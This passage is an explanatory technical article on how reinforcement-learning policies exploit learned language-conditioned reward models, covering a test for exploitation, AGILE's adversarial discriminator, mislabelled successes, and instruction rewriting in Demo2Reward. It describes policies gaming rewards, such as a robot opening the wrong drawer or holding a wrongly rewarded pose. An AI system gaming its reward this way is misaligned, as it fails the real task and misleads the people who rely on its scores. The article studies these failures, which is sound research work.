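# How policies exploit learned language-conditioned rewards

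## What is a learned language-conditioned reward, and when is a policy exploiting it?

A learned language-conditioned reward is a model that takes an instruction and a record of what an agent did, and scores how well the agent carried out the instruction. Researchers use such models in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent tries different behaviours and a training algorithm makes the ones that score well more likely. The score therefore both measures the agent's behaviour and shapes what the agent does next.

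Suppose a robot arm is told to open the middle drawer but opens the upper one instead. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this case with Robometer, a reward model for robots, and opening the wrong drawer scored as highly as opening the right one. After they trained the robot on those scores, it opened the wrong drawer more often.

Programming the reward by hand is hard because the designer has to write an interpreter that can check every permitted instruction against every state of the world, as Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. For example, the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks" allows the L to be anywhere on the board and point in any direction, with the blue blocks anywhere else. In one of their simulated grid worlds, 36 instructions of this kind had a total of 390 million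 correct end states. Real robots also have no simulator to track where everything is. Robotics groups have therefore relied on people to score each attempt, or on hand-written reward functions, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) describe in *RoboReward* as brittle and slow to tune. Learning the reward from examples replaces both methods.

### The training loop

The policy is the trained system that chooses the agent's actions. A rollout is one execution of the policy from start to finish. The reward model is a function $r(c, \tau)$ of the instruction $c$ and the rollout $\tau$. Some reward models score single states instead of the whole rollout, which changes the notation but little else.

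Training repeats one cycle. The policy receives a scene and an instruction and produces a rollout. The reward model scores it. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable, and the cycle starts again, often for thousands of rollouts. Many algorithms also hold the policy near its starting point by subtracting a penalty in proportion to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's behaviour has moved from that of the initial policy $\pi_0$:

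$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

It is zero when the trained and initial policies produce each rollout equally often, and it grows as the trained policy produces more of the rollouts that the initial policy rarely produced.

True success, $s(c, \tau)$, is 1 if the agent carried out the instruction and 0 if it did not. It appears nowhere in the cycle, so someone has to measure it without relying on the reward model. Luo and colleagues use the simulator's record of joints and contacts, and count the drawer task as done when the middle drawer is at least 54 mm open. Bahdanau and colleagues had no programmed check for their block shapes, so they judged the final states of 200 test episodes by eye.

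### Three forms of reward model

Bahdanau and colleagues trained a discriminator to estimate the probability that a state satisfies an instruction. The positive examples were instructions paired with images of finished arrangements, and the negative examples were states that the policy had reached. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the estimated probability exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. The method requires images of end results but no demonstrations of how to reach them.

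A similarity reward measures how closely a camera frame matches an instruction. An image encoder and a text encoder turn the frame and the instruction into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space, and the reward is the similarity between them. LIV, one of the rewards that Luo and colleagues tested, scores the last frame of the rollout this way. Anything that makes the two embeddings more similar can raise the score, even if it has no bearing on whether the task is complete.

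The most prominent form in robotics is now a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that accepts images and text together, fine-tuned to grade task performance. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on 45,000 scored robot episodes to give a whole video a progress score from 1 to 5. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings to estimate task progress and completion at each frame. Because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, Lee and colleagues created failure examples by pairing videos of successes with instructions that the robot had not carried out, including some that it had nearly carried out.

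A hard negative is a failure that looks much like success and that researchers use to train the reward model. An obvious candidate is the wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name, such as the upper drawer.

Any of these models can stay fixed while the policy trains on it, or keep learning at the same time. If the model is fixed, its mistakes persist throughout the policy's training. A discriminator usually learns alongside the policy because the policy supplies its negative examples, whereas researchers usually train a vision-language grader once and then freeze it. Bahdanau and colleagues, however, later froze their discriminator and continued to train the policy against it.

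The choice matters because the typical errors differ. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes two opposite errors. Reward models fitted to limited labelled data can greatly overestimate the reward in states the labels do not cover, and a policy in training finds those states. A discriminator trained against the policy can end up giving low reward to everything, because it learns to separate the policy's recordings from the examples by an irrelevant feature such as lighting. Joint training also allows the reward to drift, so that the same behaviour under the same instruction earns different amounts early and late in training.

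### Errors in the reward and errors in the data

Setting the reward against true success gives four cases.

| | Instruction carried out | Instruction not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward paid** | correct reward | false-positive reward |
| **Reward withheld** | false-negative reward | correct refusal |

When the score is graded, someone has to choose the threshold above which the policy is considered rewarded, and the counts in the table depend on that threshold.

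False-positive rewards are easy to find. In a real-robot experiment, Liang and colleagues found that Lee and colleagues' model frequently gave its maximum score to unrelated tasks, such as picking up the wrong object. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes vision-language models that tend to give the reward before the robot has finished the task. A false-negative reward is the opposite mistake. For example, the score may stay low after the arm opens the right drawer because its elbow blocks the camera.

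A mislabelled success differs from a wrongly withheld reward, although papers often call both false negatives. It arises when a discriminator trains alongside a policy that has begun to succeed. The training procedure labels everything the policy does as a negative example, so a correctly opened drawer goes into the data as a failure. Xu and Denil object to this practice because the policy's rollouts are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Bahdanau and colleagues use "false negatives" both for these mislabelled states and, in their analysis of the trained model, for rewards wrongly withheld.

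Mislabelled successes and false-negative rewards can occur separately. One mislabelled success among thousands of states may not change any of the reward model's scores. A fixed reward model that has never trained on the policy's rollouts can also fail to reward a success when no successes have been mislabelled. Mislabelled successes may well cause false-negative rewards, but that is a claim about how training works and needs separate evidence. The distinction also affects the remedy, because cleaning the data doesn't help a reward model whose camera view is blocked.

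### A test for exploitation

A policy exploits a learned reward model when it comes to earn reward more often from behaviour that does not carry out the instruction. A false-positive reward is an error of the reward model and does not by itself show exploitation. If a reward model rewards one in ten failures throughout training, and the policy fails as often at the end as at the start, the reward model is poor but the policy has not exploited it.

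The test therefore requires measuring both reward and true success for the initial and trained policies on the same starting scenes. If the share of all rollouts that fail but still earn reward grows with training, the policy is exploiting the reward. The share is taken over all rollouts because failures can stay a constant share of rewarded rollouts even as exploitation grows. For example, if training raises both rewarded successes and rewarded failures from 10% to 40% of all rollouts, failures remain half of the rewarded rollouts, but the policy is rewarded for failing four times as often.

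A shorter route would be to track the difference between average reward and average true success. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines this gap as $g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$, where $\hat{J}$ is the average reward and $J$ the average true performance, and suggests comparing it with the initial policy's gap $g(\pi_0)$, to tell a reward model that was off from the start from one whose error training has amplified. That comparison is useful, but it can miss exploitation. When reward and success are both yes-or-no, rewarded successes count in both averages and cancel, which leaves

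$$g(\pi) = \text{share of false-positive rewards} - \text{share of false-negative rewards}.$$

If both kinds of error grow by the same amount, the gap does not change. This is one reason the gap cannot replace reporting the two averages separately, as the paper warns.

The test needs two precautions. First, if the reward model is trained alongside the policy, one saved copy of it should score the rollouts from both before and after training, because reward drift alone could raise the count of rewarded failures. Second, that count might rise for another reason, such as the policy moving more decisively and so opening more drawers of every kind. Luo and colleagues control for this by training the same initial policy on true success, with the same algorithm and number of rollouts. Any increase that appears under the learned reward but not under the true one is due to the learned reward.

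The more common name for exploitation is reward hacking, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward gaming and specification gaming among its near-synonyms. Formal definitions under that name draw the line in other places. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there exist two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite order:

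$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

They prove that when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions avoids this only if both rank the policies in the same order or one ranks every policy equal. Practically every learned reward is hackable in this sense. The definition is therefore useful for identifying what could go wrong, but it can't show whether a particular policy has gone wrong.

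*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does consider the trained policy. It begins with a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and defines reward hacking as optimizing a policy for that proxy and getting lower true reward than the base policy had. This is a sensible threshold for judging whether training was worthwhile, but it is too narrow for the drawer robot, which could learn to open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often than before. The closely related term overoptimization means training on a learned reward past the point where true success stops rising and starts to fall. A policy can exploit its reward long before that point, or without ever reaching it.

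### What looks like exploitation and is not

A policy can fail because it never reaches success during training. Bahdanau and colleagues trained one policy on a hand-programmed reward that was correct by construction, and it had more trouble learning to arrange blocks than the policy trained on their learned reward. They suggest that the correct reward came too rarely, since the agent received it only at a perfect goal state. When the agent was also trained to predict when reward would come, the same algorithm reached 99.9% success. The reward had no error to exploit. In a case like this, reward and true success are both low, whereas a policy that exploits its reward must receive reward.

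If an instruction is ambiguous, a disagreement about what its words mean can look like an exploit. For example, a block in the top right corner of a grid could be called "above" a block in the bottom left, but Bahdanau and colleagues chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to use "above" only for the square immediately over the other block. A reward for the distant block is correct under the looser reading and a false positive under theirs. The criterion for true success therefore has to be set before training starts, because an evaluator who picks the reading afterwards can change whether the policy counts as exploiting the reward. The middle drawer example has little of this ambiguity.

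Luo and colleagues show that under a KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy close to its start, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average over all the initial policy's rollouts. Random noise that is drawn afresh at each scoring, with the same average for every outcome, shifts all these averages equally, so it doesn't change which outcomes become more frequent. Suppose a reward model rewards successes and also, at random, 5% of failures. As the policy succeeds more often, it fails less often, so rewarded failures also become rarer. But if the 5% all come from one particular motion of the arm, the policy can learn to repeat that motion.

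## What happens when the reward model and the policy are trained against each other?

A policy can exploit a wrongly rewarded motion only while the reward model keeps rewarding it. Joint training can remove that reward, because the policy's own states serve as the discriminator's negative examples. Bahdanau and colleagues called their version Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples (AGILE). They first released it in 2018 as *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction* and presented the final version at ICLR in 2019. To their knowledge, nobody had previously applied this family of methods to following instructions.

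AGILE's networks were tiny compared with the vision-language models that now grade robots, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. But its central difficulty is still relevant. Labelling everything the policy does as failure works well while the policy fails, but the labels become less accurate as the policy improves.

### How AGILE trains the two networks

Let $D(c,s)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that state $s$ completes instruction $c$. Training adjusts the discriminator to minimise this loss:

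$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[-\log(1-D(c,s))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[-\log D(c,g)\right].$$

The replay buffer $\mathcal{B}$ stores up to 100,000 recent states that the policy reached, each paired with the instruction the policy had at the time. The first term is large when the discriminator gives one of these states a high probability. $\mathcal{E}$ is a fixed set of instructions paired with goal states, and the second term is large when the discriminator gives one of these goal states a low probability.

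At each step $t$ the policy receives the reward

$$\hat r_t = [D(c,s_t) > 0.5],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises the sum of these rewards, with later rewards discounted by 1% per step, plus a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. Because the reward comes at every step, a policy that reaches a rewarded state early earns most by staying there. In the main experiment an episode lasts 30 steps, whether or not the agent has finished, so a good policy fills much of the buffer with completed goals.

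Fifteen parallel processes trained the policy and one trained the discriminator. Bahdanau and colleagues found it crucial to limit the discriminator's weights. After each update, they rescaled the incoming weights $w_u$ of every unit $u$ by $\min(1, 1/\lVert w_u\rVert_2)$ so that their norm never exceeded 1. They don't explain why this mattered, but a plausible reason is that the limit stops the discriminator's output from changing sharply between similar images, which makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise the example images and reject every other correct state.

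### What AGILE changed in GAIL

AGILE adapts GAIL, the method that Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL trains a discriminator to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and trains the policy to make the two indistinguishable. The aim is to match the policy's occupancy measure, the distribution of state-action pairs it encounters, to the expert's. Ho and Ermon prove that if the cost function inferred from the expert is unrestricted, the policy that is optimal for it has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. They also warn that exact matching is impractical with a finite set of demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from them.

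AGILE gives the instruction to both the policy and the discriminator, so one policy can learn many tasks. The discriminator takes states but not actions as input, so it scores the result rather than how the agent reached it. Its examples are goal states, whereas GAIL needs recordings of an expert performing the task.

This last change gives the discriminator's output a different meaning. In GAIL, labelling the policy's data as "not the expert" is correct even when the policy succeeds, and the policy is no longer pushed to change once its distribution matches the expert's. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the discriminator then outputs 0.5 in all cases. AGILE uses the output to judge whether the agent has carried out the instruction, so the same label is wrong when the policy reaches a successful state. A discriminator that always output 0.5 would also give AGILE's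 policy no reward, because the score has to exceed 0.5.

Bahdanau and colleagues changed their argument for the threshold between the two versions of their paper. In the first, they argued that a GAIL-style reward, $\log D$, would take arbitrarily low values in the states on the way to a goal. They withdrew this argument in the final version because GAIL minimises a cost and labels the two classes the other way round. The correct translation is therefore $-\log(1-D)$, which they had not tried but expected to work. They did try other thresholds and $D$ itself as the reward, with similar but slightly worse results. The threshold therefore isn't essential, although it makes the reward change more abruptly. If the score of a correct state falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a reward equal to $D$ drops by a third, but the thresholded reward falls to zero.

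### Results on spatial relations

The main experiment, GridLU-Relations, takes place on a 5×5 grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours. The agent moves like a cursor and can pick up and drop blocks. A formal grammar generates 990 instructions. Of these, 150 concern the agent's position relative to a block, and 840 ask it to put one block directly beside another in a given direction. Every scene contains one extra object as a distraction. Bahdanau and colleagues had written a program to check whether the agent had followed each instruction, so they could compare the discriminator's rewards with true success throughout training.

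Bahdanau and colleagues report that AGILE succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the policy trained on the true reward with an auxiliary reward-prediction task. Both figures are averages over five runs of 500 million steps. They built their networks around the grammar of the instructions, but a more general design that read each instruction as a plain sequence of symbols still reached 97.5%. The method needed many examples. Success reached about 60% with 8,000 goal states, and the best performance required more than 100,000.

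These results depend on a setting that Bahdanau and colleagues call the anticipated negative rate, $\rho$. Before each discriminator update, they rank a sample of the policy's states by the discriminator's current score, discard the top $1-\rho$ as possible successes, and use the rest as negative examples. At $\rho = 100\%$ every state counts as a negative, and preliminary experiments clearly showed that this kept the discriminator from learning a correct reward. The best value was 25%. With larger values the policy learned faster at first, but its success rate began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps, while at 25% it stayed stable.

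During the first 20 million steps, the discriminator's rate of false-positive rewards was between 20% and 50%, depending on $\rho$. The rate of false-negative rewards stayed below 3% throughout. With $\rho = 25\%$, the discriminator's accuracy eventually peaked at 99.5%.

Bahdanau and colleagues think the early false positives may have helped. A reward that is easy to get at first and becomes stricter could act as a curriculum, which would explain why AGILE learned more easily than a policy trained on the true reward alone. Their comparison between values of $\rho$ suggests that this explanation is incomplete. With a larger $\rho$, the discriminator became accurate sooner. False negatives were rare in every run, so most of that improvement must have come from rewarding fewer failures. The policy also started faster in these runs, so more false reward did not bring faster learning, though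 some may still be better than none. A direct test would add false positives to the programmed reward and measure whether the policy learns sooner.

### How correct behaviour can lose its reward

Bahdanau and colleagues attribute the later decline to mislabelled successes, which fill more of the buffer as the policy improves. This makes the discriminator less accurate, which then makes the policy worse. They describe this process but don't derive it, so the following calculation is an illustration, not one of their results.

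Take one instruction. Suppose a goal state $s$ makes up a fraction $p$ of the examples and a fraction $b$ of the buffer. Its contribution to the loss is

$$-p\log D(s) - b\log(1-D(s)),$$

which is smallest when $D(s) = p/(p+b)$. Now let $q$ be the share of the buffer that consists of genuine successes, and suppose that $s$ is $k$ times as common among those successes as among the examples. Then $b = qkp$, and the ideal score is

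$$D(s) = \frac{1}{1+qk}.$$

For example, the instruction might be to put a red circle above a blue square. A 5×5 grid has 20 places for such a pair. If the examples use all 20 equally, each place accounts for 5% of them. If the policy builds 20% of its correct pairs in one convenient place, then $k = 4$ for that place. Once half the buffer consists of successes, $q = 0.5$ and the ideal score there is $1/(1+2) = 0.33$, so the pair no longer earns a reward even though it is still correct.

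The table gives the ideal score for other cases. A state keeps its reward only while the score is above 0.5, which requires $qk < 1$.

| Share of successes in the buffer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 0.10$ | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| $q = 0.50$ | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| $q = 0.75$ | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Early in training, a goal state keeps its reward even if the policy heavily overuses it, but later a modest preference for that state is enough to remove the reward. High values of $q$ are easy to reach, because an agent that finishes in 8 of its 30 steps and then waits fills 73% of its share of the buffer with goal states. At that point, any placement the policy uses more than 1.4 times as often as the examples do earns no reward.

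This reward drift need not be permanent. If the policy moves to other placements or stops succeeding, the old successes gradually leave the buffer. But at 30 states per episode, the buffer holds about 3,300 episodes, so the discriminator can keep training against a placement for some time after the policy stops producing it.

The calculation assumes that the discriminator can score every placement separately. If it must give all correct placements the same score, the differences in $k$ average out and the score is $1/(1+q)$, which never falls below 0.5. The limit on the weights may have made AGILE's discriminator behave more like this, which would be consistent with the low rate of false-negative rewards.

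Bahdanau and colleagues found that false-positive rewards became more common late in training when $\rho$ was too large, which is the opposite of what the ideal calculation predicts. Mislabelled successes could still be the cause, in two ways. As successes fill the buffer, fewer of the negative examples show real failures. The discriminator also has to separate correct states from other correct states, which may spoil the features it uses to recognise failure. The paper does not test either explanation.

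### Removing only the mislabelled successes

A later experiment isolates the effect of the labels. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, including Bahdanau, trained agents in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They adapted GAIL so that the discriminator scored a complete episode against its instruction. In a second version, which they called oracle filtering, they used the simulator's true reward to remove successful episodes from the negative examples. Neither version gave the policy the true reward.

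The results below are success rates averaged over three runs. For each task, the full set contains as many demonstrations as an agent needed to learn the task by copying the expert's actions (125,000 for GoToLocal). In PickupLoc, the instruction identifies an object partly by its location, and in PutNextLocal, the agent has to put one object next to another.

| Task | Demonstrations | All episodes as negatives | Successes removed |
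|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 1/64 of the set | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| GoToLocal | full set | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| PickupLoc | 1/64 of the set | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| PickupLoc | full set | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| PutNextLocal | 1/64 of the set | 26.9% | 66.7% |
| PutNextLocal | full set | 94.9% | 97.4% |

This is strong evidence that mislabelled successes harm joint training, because the filter left all the failures in place. The harm was greatest when demonstrations were scarce. Żołna and colleagues explain that once the agent succeeds, the discriminator can tell its behaviour from the demonstrations only by quirks of the demonstrations that are unrelated to the task. Such quirks are probably easier to find in a small set.

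On PutNextLocal with the smallest set of demonstrations, a third of the episodes still failed after the filter had removed every mislabelled success, so mislabelling wasn't the only problem. The demonstrations were sufficient, since Żołna and colleagues reached 98.2% with the same set using a method that paired recordings with the wrong instructions to make negative examples. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to AGILE, whose discriminator scores single states and doesn't take actions as input.

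### The price of discarding high scores

Oracle filtering requires the true reward, so it can diagnose the problem but can't solve it where a learned reward is needed. AGILE instead infers which states are successes from the discriminator's own scores. This removes genuine successes from the negatives, but also the failures that the discriminator wrongly rewards, which are the most important ones for correcting it. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that too small a value of $\rho$ may remove the most informative negatives, and recommend tuning it for each task.

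Suppose training draws 512 states from the buffer. At $\rho = 25\%$, it keeps the 128 with the lowest scores as negative examples and discards the other 384. Early in training, 51 of the 512 might be successes and 154 might be failures that score above 0.5. All 205 are in the discarded group, so none of the wrongly rewarded failures becomes a negative example. The 128 that remain are easy cases, such as an agent crossing a grid where it has not yet touched a block. The discriminator can correct its errors only indirectly, by generalising from these cases.

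Wrongly rewarded failures become negatives again only when there are more high-scoring states than the filter discards. Later in training, there might be 358 successes and 51 such failures, a total of 409, which is 25 more than the filter discards. If the failures score lower than the successes, 25 of them become negatives and the discriminator can learn from its mistakes. The filter is least reliable when the failures score higher, because 25 successes then become negatives instead.

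The published pseudocode contains a discrepancy that affects reproduction of the method. It draws $BS/(2(1-\rho))$ states from the buffer, where $BS$ is the batch size of 256, and gives 128 as the number left after the filter. At $\rho = 25\%$ the formula gives about 171 states, and the filter would keep only 43 of them. Keeping 128 requires drawing $BS/(2\rho) = 512$. The printed formula would be correct if $\rho$ were the share to discard, but in the text $\rho$ is the share to keep. If the program ran with 43 negatives against 128 positives, that imbalance alone would have raised the discriminator's scores and made it reward more failures.

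A different repair keeps all of the policy's states and corrects the loss instead. It builds on Xu and Denil's proposal to treat the policy's behaviour as unlabelled. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) writes the loss for a reward model $R$ as

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log R] + \mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log(1-R)],$$

where $E$ is the set of successful examples, $U$ the unlabelled experience, and $\eta$ the assumed share of successes. The second term treats all the experience as failure, and the third subtracts what the successes in it should have contributed, estimated from the examples. Wrongly rewarded failures stay in the training data, which is a clear advantage over AGILE's filter.

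Even with the correction, a goal state still loses reward when the policy favours it too heavily. If $\eta$ equals the true share $q$, the ideal score of a goal state is $1/k$, or 1 if $k$ is below 1. When the policy's successes are distributed like the examples, the score is 1, compared with 0.67 under AGILE's uncorrected loss at $q = 0.5$. But when the policy favours one placement fourfold ($k = 4$), the ideal score for that placement falls to 0.25. The correction also requires a value for $\eta$. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* sets it to 0.5 throughout, but in joint training the true share changes as the policy improves.

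The same difficulty applies to AGILE's $\rho$. Bahdanau and colleagues could tell that 25% worked best on GridLU-Relations because they had a programmed check of true success, but the method is meant for tasks that lack such a check.

### Building shapes without a programmed check

GridLU-Arrangements was their attempt at such a task. The instructions ask for shapes such as lines, squares and circles. The grid always contains four blocks of one colour. In half the episodes it also contains four blocks of a second colour, which the agent should leave out of the shape. The discriminator trained on 100,000 example images, about 0.03% of the possible goal states.

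Bahdanau and colleagues had no measure of true success, so they used the learned reward to choose which policy to evaluate. They started ten training runs, saved copies of the agent periodically over 100 million steps, and picked the copy that best fooled the discriminator. In the 200 episodes they judged by eye, this copy built the correct shape 58% of the time. The success rate was 92% with four blocks but 24% with eight.

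Selecting policies by reward is a weakness, because a policy can earn a high reward either by building good shapes or by training with a discriminator that accepts bad ones. If each saved copy was scored by its own discriminator, the selection would favour runs whose discriminators accepted more bad shapes. Scoring every copy with the same discriminator would have made the scores comparable, though a policy that exploited that discriminator's errors could still have scored highest.

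Bahdanau and colleagues blame the eight-block failures on obstruction. They saw the agent move towards the correct shape, get stuck among blocks of the other colour, and fail to recover. This is plausible because an agent carrying a block can't enter an occupied cell, and eight blocks leave only 17 of the grid's 25 cells free.

The hand evaluation can't confirm that explanation, however, because it doesn't include the modelled reward for the same 200 episodes. If the failed shapes earned no reward, the policy was probably stuck, as Bahdanau and colleagues suppose. If they did earn one, the discriminator was accepting incomplete shapes or blocks of the wrong colour, and the policy would have gained little reward by correcting them. Both problems could also occur together, since an obstructed agent might learn to build the nearest arrangement that scores above 0.5. Comparing the discriminator's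 output with the human judgement for each final state would have separated these cases.

The anticipated negative rate, $\rho$, gives a further reason for doubt. Bahdanau and colleagues kept most settings from the first task, so $\rho$ may well have stayed at 25%. If the buffer resembled the evaluation episodes, and every successful episode had been in a goal state from its first step, successes would still have made up only 58% of the buffer, while the filter discarded 75%. Unless the failed episodes also passed through goal states, at least 17% of the buffer would have been failures that the filter discarded instead of using as negatives. The real figure would have been higher, because the agent needs time to build a shape before it reaches a goal state.

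### How much of the trouble was exploitation?

On GridLU-Relations, mislabelled successes are the best explanation for the late decline. Discarding more of the high-scoring states prevented the decline, even though this also discarded failures that the discriminator wrongly rewarded. If the decline had mainly happened because the policy exploited a discriminator that saw too few hard negatives, discarding those failures should have made it worse. The oracle filtering results also support this explanation.

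Exploitation may still have contributed to the decline. The discriminator gave more false-positive rewards during that period, and a policy trained on such rewards can learn to exploit them. Bahdanau and colleagues did not score early and late policies with the same saved discriminator, so the size of this contribution is unknown, and reward drift alone could explain the rise in false positives.

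With $\rho = 25\%$, the agent finished in a correct state in 99.5% of episodes, so at most 0.5% can have ended in rewarded failures, and there was almost no exploitation. The many false positives in the first 20 million steps do not count as exploitation because they became rarer as training went on. For GridLU-Arrangements, the evaluation recorded only whether the shapes were right, so the share of failures due to mislabelled successes or to exploitation is unknown.

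### Training on after the discriminator stops

Bahdanau and colleagues also tested whether a trained discriminator could teach a policy to adapt to a changed environment. After ordinary training on GridLU-Relations, they made every red square immovable. Nearly all the instructions could still be carried out, but some of the agent's old solutions no longer worked. For example, instead of carrying the red square to another block, the agent might now have to bring that block to the square. On instructions that mention a red square, success fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the discriminator and trained the policy further on its rewards, which raised success to 69.3%.

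The gain supports their view that knowing what an instruction requires transfers better than knowing how to carry it out. The discriminator had judged only the arrangement of blocks, so its judgements stayed valid when the set of movable blocks changed. But the policy remained almost 29 points below its earlier level, and we can't tell why from the success rate alone. The policy may have needed more training, or it may have learned behaviours that failed the task but that the frozen discriminator still rewarded.

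## What happens when the reward model is fixed and the policy keeps training on it?

After Bahdanau and colleagues froze their discriminator, the reward could no longer drift, and the policy's successes could no longer enter the discriminator's training data as failures. But further training could no longer correct the discriminator's mistakes either, so the policy could keep exploiting any error it found.

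Longer training makes finding an error more likely. Suppose the policy stumbles on a wrongly rewarded motion with probability $p$ in each rollout. The chance that it does so at least once in $n$ rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the policy has about a 1% chance of finding the error within 100 rollouts and a more than 99.99% chance within 100,000. Each reward for the motion then makes the policy more likely to repeat it. The calculation assumes that the policy keeps exploring as it did at the start. A policy that already earns reward by succeeding may explore less and never find the error.

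### Reward without success in Assemble-Nut

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports a clear case from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In Assemble-Nut, the arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward model was Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, used without fine-tuning. At every time step, it received the instruction and frames from the episode so far, and output 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. The policy trained only on these outputs, while the simulator recorded true success separately. Episodes continued after success, because ending them early would have revealed to the policy when it had succeeded.

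Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the robot never completed the task, so every reward was a false positive. Because the reward model was fixed, reward drift can't explain the rise. The test for exploitation lacks only a control, a policy trained on true success in the same setup. The closest comparison is in the paper's main experiments, where policies trained on the simulator's reward peaked at around 60–80% success on the MetaWorld tasks, although they received that reward only once, at the end of each episode.

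The reward model's scores on expert demonstrations of Assemble-Nut help explain the result. The model rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet in place, but only 0.6% of those in which it was. A policy that placed the nut correctly would probably have received less reward than one that lingered in a wrongly rewarded pose. Both the false positives and the rarity of rewards for correct placement contributed to the problem.

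A policy can exploit a fixed reward model even when the model's error rate is only 5.3%. If most of the errors come from one pose, a policy that holds that pose through a 100-step episode can collect a mistaken reward at nearly every step.

Starting from demonstrations did not prevent this either. The training algorithm first trained a separate policy to imitate the expert. At each step, it then chose either the imitator's action or the learner's, whichever had the higher estimated return. It estimated those returns from the learned reward, so once the wrong pose received a higher learned reward, the algorithm chose the learner's actions over the imitator's.

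### Rewriting the instruction before training

The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model's weights alone and changes the instruction that the model receives. It needs a few expert demonstrations with labels showing when the task is complete: three per task in simulation and ten on a real robot. The search for a better instruction takes place before the policy starts training:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that all begin at the first frame and end at successive later frames. Clips that end before the task is complete serve as failures.
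2. Score all the clips under the current instruction.
3. Give a second vision-language model the instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and ask it for a rewrite.
4. Keep the rewrite if it does better on the objective below, and repeat for 100 rounds.

The objective for an instruction $c$ is

$$O(c) = \text{share of failures refused} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes rewarded}.$$

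The small weight prioritizes removing false positives, but it also gives a high score of 1.00 to an instruction that never gives a reward. On PickPlace-Can, where the arm has to put a can in the right container, the original instruction scores about 0.75 and the final one 1.007. If the final instruction had rewarded even 1% of failures, it would have scored below 1.00. The researchers found that a search rarely recovers once it reaches an instruction that never gives a reward, so they ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

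The original instruction for PickPlace-Can only requires the robot to place the can into its container. The rewritten version grants a reward only if the can sits stably in a compartment and the gripper has let go and stopped moving. This rules out a reward while the arm is still carrying the can. The table gives the results on the demonstration clips for the four tasks with published error rates.

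| Task | Failures rewarded, before | Failures rewarded, after | Successes rewarded, before | Successes rewarded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

The zeros don't give the error rate on new behaviour, because they come from the same demonstrations that the search used to choose the instruction. The samples are also small. The figures for rewarded successes on NutAssembly-Square are consistent with as few as 15 clips, with five rewarded before and one after. The failures are all moments in a good demonstration before the task is finished. An expert doesn't pick up the wrong object, so the search has no examples that would favour an instruction excluding wrong-object failures.

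Some of the rewritten instructions also describe the pictures better than they describe the task. In Box-Close, the robot has to put a cover on a box. One version of the instruction rewards a wooden box that the gripper has lifted off the table, with a green dot visible on top, and doesn't mention a cover. Policies trained on different versions still reached similar success, perhaps because the cover in the gripper matches that description. According to the paper, an instruction could overfit to the demonstrations if the scene later looks different.

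Even so, policies learned much better with the new instructions. On the four MetaWorld tasks, with ten runs each, success rose by up to 40% over the original instruction, and on Coffee-Push it came close to that of policies trained on the simulator's reward. When a real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction and on par with that of a policy trained on a hand-written check of the gripper's position.

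Fewer false positives can't explain all of the improvement. On the Stick-Pull demonstrations, the original instruction produced no rewards, so the improvement there probably came from rewarding successes. The paper doesn't report how often the new instructions rewarded the trained policies' remaining failures, so we can't tell whether exploitation stopped.

### Runs in which true success kept up

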